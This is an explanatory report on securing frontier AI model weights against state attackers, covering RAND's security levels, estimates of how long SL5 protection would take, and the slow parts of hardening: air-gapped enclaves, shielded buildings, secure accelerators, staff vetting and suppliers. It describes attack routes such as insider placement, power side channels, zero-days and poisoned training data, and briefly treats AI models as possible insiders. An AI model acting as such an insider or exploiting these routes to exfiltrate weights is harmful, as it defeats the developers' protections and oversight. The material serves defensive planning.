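# Should AI developers harden against state attackers now? The debate under short AI timelines

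## What is being disputed, and what is protection against a state?

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best current capability. They keep each finished model as a set of very large files containing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of these files can run the model, and a capable state might try to steal one. Defences that could stop such a state are slow and costly to build. People who study AI disagree about whether developers should start on them now, partly because they disagree about how soon there will be a model that justifies the effort. Most of the terms in this debate come from *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND.

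### What a thief gains with the weights

A language model converts the user's words into numbers, combines them with stored numbers called weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into words. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights over an enormous body of text until the results are good. The finished weights therefore hold the result of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research, and they fit on a few disks.

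A model is expensive to train and cheap to run. RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). These figures are for an older generation of models, but the ratio between them still explains why theft is attractive, since a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

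A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Ordinary customers use the model through the developer's servers, without access to the weights, so the developer can watch for misuse and block it. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, explained in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief avoids the monitoring by running the model on other machines and can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples. The thief still needs computing power, some expertise and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the arithmetic. RAND thought that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

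The developer also cannot get the stolen copy back. A company can change a stolen password, but stolen weights keep working without the developer's consent, and the thief can copy them to machines that the developer will never see. By mid-2024, RAND knew of one leak in which a developer had permanently lost control of a leading model, and thought that a second case might also qualify. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

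Developers have other secrets worth stealing, but weights are in some ways the easiest to defend. They run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. An architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how for building better models, are harder still to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give one away.

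### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

How much protection the weights need depends on who is trying to steal them and how much effort they put in. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations rather than actors, so an intelligence agency's routine attempt on one target may fall into a lower class than its far larger operation against another. For each class, RAND defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs to withstand it. The table pairs the two scales and gives upper bounds for rough comparison. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused these figures unchanged in their July 2026 report.

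| Attacker class | People | Duration | Budget for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attempts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
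| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

State attackers appear in the last two rows, and state-level hardening means raising protection to SL4 or SL5. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation. By RAND's definitions, the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. A developer's security needs therefore depend on where its models rank among a state's priorities, which outsiders can only guess.

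The budgets may make defenders look safer than they are. A criminal gang has to buy or develop its tools, but a state has usually built them already for other targets, and RAND warned that one more attack then costs much less than the full capability did. States can also tap communications networks, offer their agents legal cover and use access they have built up over decades. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign service working in secret, and a developer has a harder problem if its own government is willing to use its powers against domestic companies.

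Some methods are realistic only for states. The report lists 38 ways of getting at weights, and Nevo and colleagues asked experts to score each one from 1 (at most a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent) for a single operation by each class of attacker. The assumed target was an average technology company with ordinary defences, plus any specific defence the method had to overcome. Placing an agent inside the company as a job applicant scored 1 for crime syndicates, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Even reaching a computer network across an air gap, a complete separation from outside networks, scored 4 for a top-priority state operation, compared with 2 for both syndicates and standard state operations.

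These scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion, and they are least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the attackers this debate is about, because the experts agreed much less about them than about weaker attackers. State attacks are hard to assess partly because they are secret. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of the top-priority state attacks they know about, so a count of publicly known attacks would understate the threat.

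### What changes between SL3, SL4 and SL5

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3. For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum for a system at that level. It offered these lists as guidance for security teams, not as a formal standard. SL1 and SL2 amount to good professional practice, such as encrypting files, updating software promptly and requiring more than a password to log in. SL2 leaves a large gap because its threat model does not include the developer's own staff.

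SL3 closes that gap mainly by letting fewer people access the weights and limiting what they can do with them. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation showing why the number of people matters. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees and is 98 per cent confident that each would never steal the weights. If all 50 can read the full file and each decides independently, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. That leaves an almost two-thirds chance of a leak, even though every employee is highly trusted. The 98 per cent figure is illustrative, not measured, and bribery or blackmail might well affect several colleagues at once, but the risk would be worrying even if the estimate were only roughly right.

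Researchers still have to work with the model, so at SL3 they do it through restricted software. An authorised employee can run or test the model but has no command that copies the weights file, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer stores the weights centrally on dedicated machines, watches for unusual behaviour and hires outside specialists to try to steal the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the list of authorised people. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

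At SL4, the developer stops trusting software to enforce the important rules. State attackers hold stocks of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, and an attacker with the right flaw can switch off a software check. RAND therefore moved the critical protections into hardware, which an intruder cannot rewrite remotely in the same way. One example is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the only way out carries one megabyte per second (a speed chosen for illustration), each terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to extract, which gives the defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and inexpensive in practice, while others thought them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate users.

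The SL4 benchmark also includes confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it. This protects the weights while the model runs, when the computer has had to decrypt them and disk encryption no longer helps. Under SL4, the developer also audits the code inside its hardware, periodically tests employees' integrity, vets investors and gives the security team the authority to overrule colleagues who want to move faster. Measures at this level reduce productivity considerably, and RAND found that those that reduced it most were also the most controversial.

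SL5 adds a network with no connection to the outside world, which holds the weights except where a model is serving users. Rules on data transfer prevent even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room, and everyone who enters is supervised. The developer buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own. When something breaks, the developer accepts a longer outage rather than plugging in an outside device to repair it.

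Computers isolated from networks can still leak information through side channels, such as their power use. In an example Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris, a common encryption method relies on multiplying and squaring numbers, which draw different amounts of electricity, so an attacker who can measure the power supply closely enough can work out the secret key within minutes. The SL5 benchmark's defenses against such attacks are to add noise and delays, and to make the model take the same time over every response.

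RAND also raised the number of independent security layers across the three levels, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would still hold after the others had failed. Two barriers that rely on the same login system are closer to one, since an attacker who breaks that system has passed both. RAND added layers because state attackers may know of methods that defenders have never heard of, and a developer cannot close a gap it does not know about, so it can only put other layers behind it.

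A model that serves the public fits badly into this scheme because customers have to be able to reach it. In 2024 RAND judged that protecting a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers was not feasible, and it expected developers to need help from the national security community to complete SL5. It has since become more optimistic about running models after training. In August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for SL5 facilities for this purpose and concluded that developers could already build them with proven technologies. Such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access, and RAND recommended it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These uses are very different from serving a chatbot to millions of users, and the design does not cover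 training.

The benchmarks may not provide the security their names imply. RAND's wording for SL5 is noticeably weaker than for the other four levels, as the table shows. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, much of the money spent on moving from SL3 to SL5 would be wasted.

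### The dispute

The dispute over when to start arises because two durations may not match, and nobody knows either one. The first is the lead time, which runs from the decision to build a protection until it works, and may be years for some SL5 measures. The second is the time until the protection is needed. That depends on a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability. A timeline is called short if it puts very powerful AI within a few years. If the lead time is longer than the time until the protection is needed, there will be a period of exposure, in which a model worth a state's top-priority effort exists without matching protection. If the lead time is much shorter, a developer that started at once will have slowed its research and paid for defences well before it needed them. The parties disagree about both durations and about whether starting too late or too early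 would be worse.

Four positions recur. Advocates of hardening now, who typically hold short timelines, want developers to begin work on SL4 and SL5 immediately, whatever their current models can do. Others favour building in stages, with each level working properly before the developer pays for the next. RAND gave the same general advice in 2024. A third group would start now on slow items such as buildings and staff vetting, so that developers could put strong protection in place quickly if needed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about algorithmic insights, call this optionality. A fourth group doubts that a commercial developer can attain SL5, or that the protection would be worth its cost.

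## How long do published estimates say it would take?

Published figures for the time needed to reach SL5 range from about twelve months to five years. Much of that spread exists because the figures measure different things. The shortest is a forecast for an emergency programme with full government backing and a large workforce of AI systems. The two- and three-year figures are goals. The longest is attributed to RAND, but its origin is unconfirmed.

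### RAND's "years" and the method behind it

Most later figures rely on RAND's 2024 report because it defined the levels. RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the work towards the higher levels "may require years to implement". The report doesn't estimate how many years SL5 would take. It comes closest in a passing remark that treats "a few years" as a short time to move up several levels.

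SL5 was out of reach in 2024 partly because some of the equipment did not exist. For instance, RAND recommended developing a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that uses secret keys without revealing them. But RAND excluded from the benchmark any measure that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. On RAND's account, then, reaching SL5 requires a great deal of engineering but no scientific breakthrough, so specialists could in principle estimate how long it would take.

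RAND interviewed 32 people (31 according to the report's conclusion) about how feasible each method of attack was, but did not set out to estimate how long hardening would take. Eight of the interviewees were senior security staff at frontier developers, six were other senior staff there, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. Six more came from government national security posts, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The team showed them draft scores, collected objections and then held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND set each score at a rough "center of mass" of opinion and disregarded claims that known cases contradicted.

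RAND used those scores to assign each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the matching attack, then revised the lists in further rounds of consultation. The method chapter describes four steps, none of which involved estimating how long a defence takes to build. The estimate of "years" is therefore a general judgement by people who had spent months on the subject, not a result of the scoring.

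RAND's experts disagreed so much about SL4 and SL5 that a single estimate of lead time would have been hard to defend. On the most optimistic view, protection against a state takes only as long as finishing SL3. On the most pessimistic, a developer could complete every item on the SL5 list and still not be protected. The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which mattered most, so they could not tell a developer in a hurry which slow measures it could skip.

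RAND's wording can support the claim that no developer could reach SL5 quickly in 2024, but it does not establish whether the work takes two years or six.

### Where the five-year figure comes from

The most quoted number appears in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, in which Jeffrey Ladish said the RAND report suggested it might take "as long as five years" to do some of the necessary research and development (Ladish, 2024). Ladish directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, and worked on security at the AI company Anthropic until 2022. When he spoke, RAND had published only an interim version, which he described as ten pages long, and the full report followed a few months later.

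The figure does not appear in the seven chapters of the full report, or in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, a late 2023 article for which Nevo and his co-author Dan Lahav discussed the interim report. Nevo did tell VentureBeat it was plausible that models would matter greatly to national security within two years, but that estimate concerns how soon models would become important, not how long securing them would take. The highlights that Rodriguez and Harris published from their August 2024 interview with Nevo contain no lead time.

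The number may appear in the interim report, or Ladish may have heard it from its authors. He said that he had talked to them, especially Nevo and Lahav, and that they had influenced his thinking. Until someone finds the number in a RAND document, anyone who cites five years as RAND's estimate is relying on Ladish's account.

His claim was also narrower than later versions of it. "As long as" marks the top of a range, and "some of" the research excludes the rest of it, along with construction, purchasing and hiring. Ladish said he did not know enough to judge whether the figure was right and invited people to prove it wrong. An automatically generated summary posted with the talk omitted most of these qualifications and stated that SL5 "could take 5 years of R&D". The figure is reasonable evidence that someone close to RAND's work feared very slow research in early 2024, but it has almost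 no support as an estimate of the whole job. It could be too high, or it could be too low because it leaves out construction time.

### Targets of two and three years

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, brings together developers, data centre operators, security engineers and government specialists. Lisa Thiergart, one of its two leaders, said in a May 2025 talk that the group wanted to give American developers the option of deploying SL5 "within the coming three years", and ideally sooner (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She informally estimated that most frontier developers were then finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few very advanced ones might have begun on parts of SL4.

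In the same talk, she said the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years. She had just said that human-level AI might be less than two years away, so this shorter period seems to come from a forecast of when developers will need the protection. The three-year figure is how quickly the group hoped to do the work. She did not base either number on how long particular tasks would take, and she thought the effort was already about three years late.

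The three-year aim is also based on a modified SL5. Thiergart argued that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States or replace foreign technical staff with US citizens, and that American security clearances were too slow for the industry. She proposed compensating controls, which are protections that make up for a missing one. RAND's SL5 benchmark is stricter about suppliers and calls for protection equivalent to the American rules for top-secret intelligence material. A developer that followed RAND's list exactly could easily need more than three years. One that used substitutes might finish sooner, but it would have to show that they hold against an OC5 operation. Thiergart also considered it an open question whether a model could keep answering users at SL5 at all.

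*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, splits the mission into two periods. Developers first gain the ability to reach SL5 "in the coming years", and can then activate it within three to six months of deciding to. The full lead time is the sum of the two, so a developer that had the option ready in three years and then decided to use it would wait up to another six months. The institute thought it likely that, without a change of course, AI would be automating AI research before anyone reached SL5. The task force adopted its target in the hope of beating that expectation, so the target is not a prediction.

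The published target date has not changed so far. An undated page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes Thiergart's group as charting a path to data centres that are secure against states by 2028, which matches the earlier estimate of three years from May 2025. The page, which appears to be from 2026, also announces a prototype SL5 data centre for "this year" and gives the time until the technology is needed as one to two years. Thiergart gave the same interval in 2025, so the estimated date of need has moved perhaps a year later. If the later estimate is right, the group has a slightly better chance of finishing in time.

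Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposes a national programme, led from the White House, to create the option of SL5, and gives a similar period, two to three years, over which agencies would have to coordinate. It does not forecast that the country could reach SL5 in that time. It says only that if national security came to depend on protecting these systems tomorrow, the United States would still be "years away" from being able to do so. The plan runs from a feasibility study through small pilot facilities to full-scale construction, but gives no duration for any of these steps. For hardware research, it sets a minimum goal of Technology Readiness Level 5 on a nine-level scale, at which engineers have tested a component in realistic conditions but do not yet have a finished product.

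Nevo led the RAND study, so his choice of two or three years carries more authority than most. He seems to have thought that government attention over that period would achieve something substantial, but it is unclear whether he expected a working SL5 facility by the end.

### Twelve months in the AI 2027 forecast

The shortest of these estimates, and the only explicit forecast, comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and China steals the leading American model. *Security Forecast* estimates that a top-priority government effort would take a leading developer from level 3 to level 5 in about twelve months. It adapts RAND's levels to rate the protection of weights and of algorithmic insights separately, and the twelve months apply to weights. The American developer in the scenario is at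 level 3 in December 2026, reaches level 4 by August 2027 and level 5 by December 2027.

Dean published the polls he drew on. The larger took place in November 2024 at an AI security workshop in Berkeley, where 27 of 30 participants answered. Seventeen (63 per cent) agreed that no AI company would successfully implement SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the US government helped. Five disagreed and five were neutral. Respondents also considered whether SL5 across an entire frontier development effort would take less than six months if the government made AI security its top defence priority, with a dedicated budget of more than $100 billion. Six agreed that it would, six were neutral and fifteen (56 per cent) disagreed.

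These answers support the view that SL5 needs government help. They give only a rough lower bound on the lead time and no upper bound, because a person who rejects "less than six months" may have had eight months or eight years in mind. The sample is also small. Even a random sample of 27 from a large population of security specialists would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way on the 56 per cent figure. These respondents had instead chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, and Dean calls them security professionals without listing their jobs or employers. People who attend such an event probably take theft by states more seriously than the average specialist does, but it is hard to say whether that would raise or lower their estimates of the lead time.

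The twelve-month estimate is based on a second, smaller poll of ten people on a video call in January 2025. Dean reports a response rate of 90 per cent, so there may have been only nine answers. The group put the chance that the US government would learn of a theft of frontier weights within a month at 46.9 per cent. If the government learned that China had stolen a model with expert hacking skills, the group saw a 32.8 per cent chance that it would step in urgently and raise security to SL5 within six months. Dean inferred the twelve months from these answers.

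Dean gave no calculation for going from a one-in-three chance of six months to an estimate of twelve, so that step is a judgement. The question also mixes willingness with ability. Someone who thought the government could do the job in four months but would not bother should have given a low probability, and so should someone who expected a full effort to take three years. Dean acknowledged high uncertainty and invited people to dispute his numbers. His dates are also imprecise. In his forecast for algorithmic insights, the text has the American developer reaching level 5 in 2028, after another three to six months of work, but the data table puts it there in December 2027.

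Dean also asked the January group for the probability that Stargate, a very large American computing project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. The group put it at 41.5 per cent. That allowed just under three years, close to the task force's target. Dean raised the probability for his own scenario because it assumes faster AI progress and earlier government involvement than the respondents may have expected. The group had only ten people, but it gave a direct probability for a fixed date.

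Dean's forecast relies on AI labour, and this assumption limits its use elsewhere more than any other. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of AI research in December 2026, multiplies it by 25 in August 2027 and by 1,000 in December 2027. By August 2027, the developer's systems can do the hacking tasks of a team of 250 top specialists in one working day. Much of that skill would go into finding and repairing flaws, so the developer could do far more security work in the twelve months than a human team could. Attackers in the scenario also have powerful AI, which Dean allowed for, but the defender has the better model for most of the period. A developer that started the same programme with mostly human labour would have no reason to expect to finish by the same date.

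### The figures side by side

The table sets out what each figure assumes. Where a source leaves an assumption open, the entry reads "not stated".

| Source and figure | Starting level | End level | Government help | AI labour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024: "years" for some measures | Not stated | SL5 | Probably needed | Not stated | General judgement after interviews and workshops |
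| Ladish, 2024: up to five years for some of the research | SL2 to SL3, by his own guess | SL5 | Not stated for this figure | Not stated | Attributed to RAND, origin unconfirmed |
| Thiergart, 2025: three years | Mostly SL2 to SL3 | Option to deploy SL5 | Needed, together with industry | Not stated | Target |
| Institute for Security and Technology: three to six months | Option in place | SL5 in operation | Not stated for this step | Not stated | Target |
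| Nevo, 2025: two to three years | "Years away" from SL5 | Option to deploy SL5 | Programme led by the White House | Not stated | Period for a proposed programme |
| Dean, 2025: about twelve months | Level 3 for weights | Level 5 for weights | Top national priority | Superhuman by the end | Author's judgement from a poll of ten |

RAND and Dean define level 5 differently. RAND's SL5 requires withstanding "most" OC5 operations and gives no more exact success rate. Dean's level 5 is a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an OC5-class attacker who tries to steal the weights in under two months. Dean's standard is not necessarily much stricter, because RAND's OC5 operations last for years and a state that fails can try again.

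The odds of keeping the weights safe depend heavily on the time limit. Suppose that a system just meets Dean's standard, and that a state makes a fresh attempt every two months, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success. The weights then have about a 54 per cent chance of surviving two years (0.95^12) and a 40 per cent chance of surviving three (0.95^18), so the system would narrowly thwart "most" two-year campaigns but not most three-year ones. Real attempts are not independent. A sound defence may keep working, which raises the odds of survival, while an attacker who learns from each failure lowers them. Dean may also have meant the two months to cover only the copying of the file, since he used them to work out how fast a thief would have to move it. His standard would then be harder to meet, because the attacker could spend years preparing.

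The estimates also differ in scope. Dean's twelve months cover only protecting weights from theft, while the workshop statement about six months concerned a whole development effort. Nevo wanted protection against tampering and sabotage as well as theft, and Thiergart wanted defences that treat AI models as possible insiders. These wider aims require more work, so part of the gap between one year and three could remain even if everyone agreed on how fast it could be done.

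For planning, two to three years with serious government support is the most defensible reading of the 2025 figures, mainly because the people who chose it were closest to the engineering. The estimate is still uncertain. It describes having the option of SL5, its authors had reasons to pick an ambitious target, and the one group that put a probability on a similar date thought success slightly less likely than failure. Twelve months is better treated as a fast case that depends on AI labour and a national emergency.

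### What changed in 2026

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) devoted the first version of the task force's later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to requirements that developers must plan "years in advance", including building facilities and buying hardware. They did not estimate a total time, but their decision to write these requirements first suggests that they expect physical and organisational work to determine how long the effort takes.

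RAND's August 2026 design for SL5 data centres relies on proven technologies, which also suggests there is little reason to expect a long wait for research before developers can run trained models at SL5. There is therefore little reason to apply Ladish's five-year estimate, which concerned research and development, to running trained models. Planning, purchasing and construction would still take time. A developer that wants SL5 protection while training a model cannot assume that it, too, would avoid a long wait for research.

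## Which parts of the work take longest?

A developer can work on many protections at once, so the lead time for SL5 is shorter than the protections' lead times added together. It depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another. Suppose a secure building takes two years and the chips for it take three. If both start today, the developer waits three years, plus the time to install and test the chips. Opening the building six months early would not shorten that wait, because the chips would still not be ready. A six-month delay to the chips would delay the whole project by six months.

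### Quick measures and slow ones

A developer can carry out the quick measures with the staff, buildings and machines it already has. It can cut the list of people who may read the weights, require a second person's approval for sensitive actions, and limit how much data its servers send out. Each of these should take weeks or months. The slow measures can take years because they depend on things that do not exist yet or that other organisations control, such as shielded buildings, AI chips with the right protections, vetted staff and trusted suppliers. Neither RAND's benchmarks nor the task force's standard gives a duration for each measure, so the division here between quick and slow is based on what each measure depends on.

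The same measure can be quick to introduce at one security level and slow at another. At SL3, two existing employees can start approving each other's actions as soon as the software requires it. When an action involves the weights, the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least one of the two to hold the developer's highest internal clearance, so the rule cannot take effect until the developer has vetted enough people.

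Output limits change similarly at SL5, where hardware caps how much data can leave the protected area. To keep legitimate traffic under the cap, the developer may have to move systems that use a lot of data inside that area, or remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answers. Redesigning research tools around the cap will probably take longer than installing it. The cap won't work unless the weights are much larger than the outputs researchers need.

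### The task force's long-lead list

Thiergart and colleagues published their standard for long-lead requirements in March 2026, and the web edition, updated in June, contains 43 controls in 10 families. The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which means it keeps the catalogue's wording and adds settings or guidance. For example, the catalogue requires double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance to and exit from the protected area. A developer that already follows the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 adds.

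Fourteen of the 43 controls concern purchasing and supply chains, and eleven concern protecting systems and communications. SL5 also requires the ordinary controls in existing high-security rules, but the list leaves most of them out, evidently on the assumption that developers can add them later. The task force's aim of activating SL5 within six months makes sense only if that assumption is right.

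The task force was well placed to judge lead times because security chiefs and engineers from frontier developers contributed, though the acknowledgements note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents. But the task force exists to make developers prepare early, and without a duration for each control, nobody can check whether each one really takes years. Some look much quicker. For example, removing cameras and microphones from secure rooms would take a few days in an existing office. The case for a long lead time rests on fewer items, with at least one in each of the standard's five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain.

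### Network and buildings

The standard's air-gapped SL5 network is meant mainly for developers whose models are close to automating AI research, and who therefore gain more from running them internally than from selling access. Inside it, sealed areas called weight enclaves hold the most valuable models and every system that reads their weights. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the cap on outgoing data must be moved on encrypted disks or similar media.

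The single-site enclave takes longest in the network stream because it affects where the developer builds, how much power the site needs and how many chips it must hold, all of which the developer has to settle before construction. A company that has planned its training around several linked sites cannot switch to a single site later by changing the network settings.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that their rule may make training across several sites infeasible. During training, chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights, usually many times an hour. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that, for example, sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could combine their corrections once a day by carrying disks between them. A 90-day run would then include about 90 exchanges between sites, instead of the many thousands in a conventional run. The standard says that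 evidence could change the rule, but it leaves open whether long-distance links can be made safe enough to avoid carrying disks, so a developer choosing sites today has to guess.

In the physical stream, the building's shell takes longest. The standard is based partly on the rules that American intelligence agencies apply to rooms holding their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with shielding against radio signals and equipment that stops outsiders from reading the computers' activity in the power supply. Every pipe and cable has to enter without breaking the barrier. The standard calls for these defences to be included in the original construction as far as practicable, because a single gap can make the rest ineffective.

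Racks inside the enclaves need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. A developer can buy shielded racks for an existing building more easily than it can rebuild the walls. Approval might add more time. The draft lets a developer's own security chief certify the building, but describes it as unclear how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation.

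### AI chips

The slowest work in the machine stream is on accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. A general-purpose processor, called the host, normally directs a group of accelerators. If attackers take over the host, they may be able to read the accelerators' memory. The standard therefore requires accelerators that can block the host's access, encrypt the data they send to each other, resist physical tampering and run only approved code.

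Chip designers have to include these features before tapeout, when they send the final design to the factory, because buyers cannot add them afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop and that customers have to approach chip makers while the architecture is still open. Even then, customers may not get what they ask for, because few companies make this hardware. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, identifies the small number of suppliers as a limit on buyers' leverage.

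Current chips offer some confidential computing, but the standard describes three gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside the host processor. An attacker who breaks into that area may defeat both protections. Commercial chip makers also do not promise to stop physical attacks. Current products also cannot prevent composition attacks, in which an intruder combines several permitted operations to get data out.

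NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system narrows the first gap and leaves the others uncertain. It extends confidential computing to a whole rack and encrypts every connection inside it, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. The rack's 72 graphics chips and 36 host processors share one security domain. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the company's confidential computing reaches up to 98 per cent of unsecured performance. That is a vendor's best case, but it suggests that speed may no longer be the main obstacle. Since the security domain includes the host processors, the graphics chips do not appear to have the independence that the standard requires. Encrypting the connections also does not protect data once it is decrypted inside a chip.

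Verification is difficult at this scale too. Remote attestation lets a chip prove cryptographically which software and settings it is running. A session on NVIDIA's technology at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) presented it as a challenge to attest dozens of chips and switches as one trusted system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for a purpose-built device that would keep weights behind a minimal interface, partly for national security settings where trusted execution is too weak. If that assessment is right, the next generation of commercial chips may not be enough either.

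A developer might avoid part of the wait. Thiergart and colleagues suggest restricting accelerators to a small set of combined operations that specialists have checked for leaks, individually and in sequence. This would need no help from the chip maker, but it would make the software harder to write. It also would not protect the chip from someone who could physically open it, so the building and staff would have to provide that protection.

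### Staff and suppliers

The slowest part of personnel work is assembling enough people with the highest internal clearance. The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort. At least two of them must be present at all times. If a site needs people inside day and night, filling two posts takes 336 hours a week. That requires more than eight full-time employees working 40-hour weeks, before accounting for holidays or illness. Each separate secure area adds to that number.

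Vetting these people takes time because a company has to collect and check their histories without a government's access to records. The standard asks candidates to complete a private version of the American government's clearance form, and adds interviews with the candidate and referees for the top two levels. It does not yet settle how to screen foreign nationals equally thoroughly, or how much monitoring states with strict privacy laws would allow. It also expresses doubt that private vetting is enough against a top-priority state operation. If private vetting is not enough, developers would need government contracts, shared information or new legal powers, and they do not control the timing of any of these.

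Location makes staffing harder. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that leading engineers would not want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The standard lets them work from remote offices, for instance in San Francisco, connected to the data centre by encrypted links. Those offices have to meet the same physical security rules, so keeping engineers in the city means building additional secure rooms there. The standard also shortens the wait for new staff by allowing provisional access during vetting if the developer adds other safeguards.

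Finding suppliers the developer has good reason to trust is the slow part of securing the supply chain. An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can install a hidden way around every other protection. The developer therefore has to assess its suppliers, write security requirements into their contracts and make sure the same terms apply to subcontractors. The standard extends these checks to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. It also calls for alternative suppliers where possible, but some components may have few or none. An American government programme for trusted chip factories could help with certain parts, but private companies can use it only for government work.

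*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that rival states would all trust, and warns that confidence in its hardware might require years of collaboration. A single developer has an easier task because it does not have to convince a rival government, but it still relies on many of the same companies for its chips.

The standard also treats training data as part of the supply chain, since attackers can hide harmful material in it. Developers have to hold outside data in a separate area until they have screened it. They can build that area on a schedule, but the standard concedes that no available screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers. More time and money might not produce one by any particular date.

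### New data centres and later changes

Companies are meanwhile building data centres that may hold these models. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Brass Gershovich conclude that these sites are not on course to withstand advanced state attackers. They drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They report that companies building AI data centres in the United States increased their spending on physical assets by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024 and plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Limits on energy and permits will push many sites outside the West, where Grunewald and Brass Gershovich expect them to be especially vulnerable. The data centres also use some Chinese-made components, which they want governments to identify before moving production elsewhere.

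The gap exists partly because builders have had little suitable guidance. The Foundation for American Innovation examined widely used security standards and found that they were not written with AI training in mind. Ordinary standards rely on security equipment inspecting the important traffic as it crosses the edge of the data centre. In a training cluster, huge volumes pass between accelerators over links that have no equivalent inspection points. Current data centre standards also rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals, except for classified sites. Operators must therefore either treat an AI cluster as a traditional data centre or devise their own rules.

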